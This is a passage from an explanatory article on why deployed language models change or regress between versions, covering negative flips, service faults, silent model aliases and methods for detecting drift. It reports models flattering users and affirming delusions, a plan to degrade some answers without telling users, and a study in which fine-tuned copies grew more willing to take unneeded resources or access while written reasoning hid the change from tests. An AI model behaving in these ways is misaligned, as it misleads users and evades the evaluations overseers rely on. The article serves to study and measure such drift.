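The result on happy numbers is harder to dismiss, because the answer is a count. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. With the instruction, the March version scored 83.6% and the June version 35.2%. The June version was no worse at answering immediately, but it no longer wrote out the working that had made the March version good at the task. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability.

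They also argued that later fine-tuning should mostly change behaviour, because capabilities come from pretraining, which a company doesn't repeat for a finished model. This now looks too optimistic, since the *CapTrack* tests found that fine-tuning lowered some models' scores on knowledge, mathematics and code. GPT-4's four-point drop on the medical exam could therefore reflect either changed behaviour or lost capability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

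Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction between changed behavior and lost ability is little comfort to users. People spend a lot of effort finding prompts that work, and a change in a model's behavior can break those prompts as thoroughly as a lost ability would.

### Regressions that an average hides

Suppose that a company tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions:

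| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The company can truthfully report that accuracy rose from 80% to 84%, but the new version wrongly answers 60 (7.5%) of the 800 questions that the old version answered correctly. If these failures are spread at random, a pharmacist who relied on 20 of the old correct answers has a 79% chance of now getting a wrong answer to at least one of those questions.

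In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied image classifiers and used the term *negative flip* for an image that the old model classifies correctly and its replacement gets wrong. They trained two copies of the same network on the same images, starting from different random weights. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images one was right and the other wrong. Because the copies were equally accurate, replacing one with the other would produce negative flips on about half of those images, or 5.2% of the test set, even with no change to the training data. A language model retrained from scratch can also lose a correct answer this way, even if no filter removed the relevant page.

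To judge whether a number of flips is high, Yan and colleagues compare it with the number to expect if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated:

relative rate = share of negative flips / (old accuracy × new error rate)

In the example, this is 0.06 / (0.80 × 0.16), or 47%. For one pair of identically designed networks, it was 30%.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-4 must therefore have gone from right to wrong on between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions, and from wrong to right on up to 4%.

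Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for negative flips in five real updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, each old version solved between 43 and 125 tasks, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of those. Each new version therefore failed at least 8% of the tasks that the old one had solved.

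Some of the new mistakes were on easy questions. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. In a school problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, Qwen3 gave the wrong answer that results from counting one weekday instead of five.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on images the old model had classified correctly. This cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of images and left the error rate almost unchanged. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied text classifiers that developers retrain when new data arrive. Blending the old model's weights with the new one's reduced negative flips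 and kept the gain in accuracy.

Anyone who still has the old model can also send risky questions back to it, as Sheng and Lu tried, but those questions are hard to identify. The new model's confidence was the most useful warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often with code and harder mathematics. These signals require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies with closed models don't provide.

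### Changes outside the model

A chatbot can get worse while its weights stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults in the company's service. One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

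The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. For example, dropping "bleeding" after "ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of" would make the model produce a less suitable word.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. User complaints eventually led the company to investigate.

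The complaints were right in this case, but user complaints are generally weak evidence that a model has got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and many users saw no problem. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a popular explanation among sceptics in 2023 was that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. Reports of decline may also lead people to blame an update for mistakes they would once have ignored. A specific complaint, such as Thai characters in an English answer, is much more useful than a general impression that the model has become stupid.

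Companies also change the system prompt, as OpenAI did when it first tried to stop GPT-4o flattering users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its own chatbot. Other companies' software reaches the model through an interface called an API and usually supplies its own system prompt, so it may not have benefited.

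A company can also weaken a model's answers on purpose. The first version of the same document described limits on help with developing leading language models, such as designing their training infrastructure. Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, quotes the original text, including an estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, without telling the user, by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or applying a small adapter.

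Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. Some also worried that researchers could no longer benchmark the model properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether a low score in this area came from the model or the hidden limits.

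Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days of publishing the document. According to Willison, the company explained that visible limits take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, but it called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Under the revised rules, its apps pass such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. The API blocks them by default and gives a reason.

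### The same name, different results

Some model names refer to whichever version is current. Developers who request "gpt-5-chat-latest", for example, get the model that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used this name in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* to test how the model responds to people who are developing delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders recorded harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

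An earlier project ran the same 14 scenarios under that model name in mid-August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues ran them in early October, the ratio was roughly ten to one in favour of helpful behaviour. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the reversal. The change was an improvement, but it would have invalidated any safety assessment based on the August results. The study can't show what OpenAI had changed.

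Testing through the API may also poorly reflect what ordinary users see. In the ChatGPT window, GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often as it did through the API, and showed slightly more than half as much harmful behaviour. These figures are rough, since each comparison used only 14 conversations with a simulated user, and the human graders agreed only moderately.

A dated version name should be more dependable, because it is supposed to refer to one fixed model. But Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, got opposite results a month apart from a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. In this experiment, a program tries 11 styles of prompt, GPT-4o judges the resulting answers, and the program then uses the winning styles more often. Liu measured how strongly preferences from one kind of task, A, carried over to another,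 B:

γ = ‖*w*(A then B) − *w*(B alone)‖ / ‖*w*(B alone)‖

Here *w* is the list of weights the program has given to the styles, and γ is zero if nothing carries over. In May 2026, γ averaged 1.18 over eight runs on one pair of tasks. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight runs.

Liu's experiment doesn't show that OpenAI silently updated the model, although Liu concluded that it must have. Liu used GPT-4o through a reseller, which could have changed the model's settings or supplied a different model. On 27 June, Liu repeated the test through another reseller, and the strong effect returned. An update by OpenAI should have affected both resellers, unless the company had already reversed it. A fault in the experiment is also possible. If GPT-4o's verdicts had stopped reaching the program, the weights would never have changed, and γ would have been exactly zero every time.

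### How small a change can a test detect?

Kaplan points out that no earlier study of deployed models reports the smallest change it could have detected. Kaplan's own method, from October 2026, treats a test of a model's behaviour as a measuring instrument that needs calibrating.

The first step is a *null test*, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. Any difference between them must come from chance or from the scoring. In Kaplan's main test, a typical difference was about three percentage points, so a three-point change between versions would be little evidence that the model had changed.

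Next, Kaplan created changes of known strength by fine-tuning copies of a model on a set of 6,000 medical questions with answers. In each copy's training set, a different share of the answers was subtly harmful. If the test works, it should show worse behavior in copies trained on more harmful advice.

The smallest change that the test would detect four times out of five is

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

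The standard error measures how much a result varies by chance, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Halving the smallest difference a test can detect therefore takes four times as many questions. To distinguish a misconduct rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

When the test finds no change, Kaplan also reports how large a change the test could have missed. A statement such as "any drift is probably smaller than three points" is more useful than "no drift".

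Kaplan applied the method to Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers. One set of questions tested whether the model would turn down resources or access that its task didn't require. The table shows how many percentage points its share of acceptable answers fell below that of a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
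|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall with reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall with reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice seemed unaffected, and Kaplan could rule out a fall of much more than three points. The same copy fell 30 points with reasoning off. The gap was even wider in medicine, where it gave harmful answers to 2% of new questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

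Only 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, shrinking the drop from about 21 points to 5. Even repeated dots in place of reasoning seemed to hide some of it, though this result is less certain. The written reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers, so the model wasn't planning misconduct and then concealing it.

One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Whatever the cause, a company that shortens or switches off reasoning to save money could expose a change that its tests had missed. Kaplan therefore recommends testing models with and without reasoning.

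The study used only two small open models, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase, so the evidence for hidden drift comes from a single model with 9 billion parameters. Kaplan also created the changes deliberately, so the results don't show how often a provider's updates have this effect. The questions looked like test questions, which a model might answer more carefully than questions from real users.

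### What users can do

Developers who use a model through an API can often ask for a dated version, which prevents most planned changes from reaching them unannounced. A dated version doesn't protect them from faults in the service, as users of Claude Sonnet 4 found. People who use a chatbot's website or app usually have less choice of version.

A private set of test questions helps both groups. The pharmacist could collect 100 questions from ordinary work, check the answers against a reliable reference, and include some rare side effects that public tests are unlikely to cover. Keeping the questions private makes it less likely that a new version of the model will have learned the answers from its training data. The pharmacist should ask them through the same app and with the same settings as in daily use, and save the full replies. Scoring the facts separately from the format would show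 whether an update has damaged the model's knowledge or only its presentation. Liu recommends repeating these checks monthly.

Testers need to ask each question several times, because a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will still sometimes get it wrong. But if it fails three times out of ten, something has probably changed, because an unchanged model would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Running the whole test twice on the old version shows how many answers change by chance.

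A test of 100 questions will still miss small declines. If the old version gets about 80% right, comparing the two versions' average scores would reliably detect only a fall of at least about 16 points. Comparing the versions question by question lowers that threshold to about 11 points, if answers change as often as in the 1,000-question example. Detecting a four-point change that way would take nearly 800 questions. With a short test, reading every answer that has gone from right to wrong is therefore more useful than watching the average.

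Providers also withdraw dated versions. In 2023, OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. A business that depends on a dated version should run the old and new versions side by side while both are available, and decide in advance which failures would stop it from switching. If it can't accept the new version, it needs a tested alternative from another supplier or an open model whose weights it has saved.
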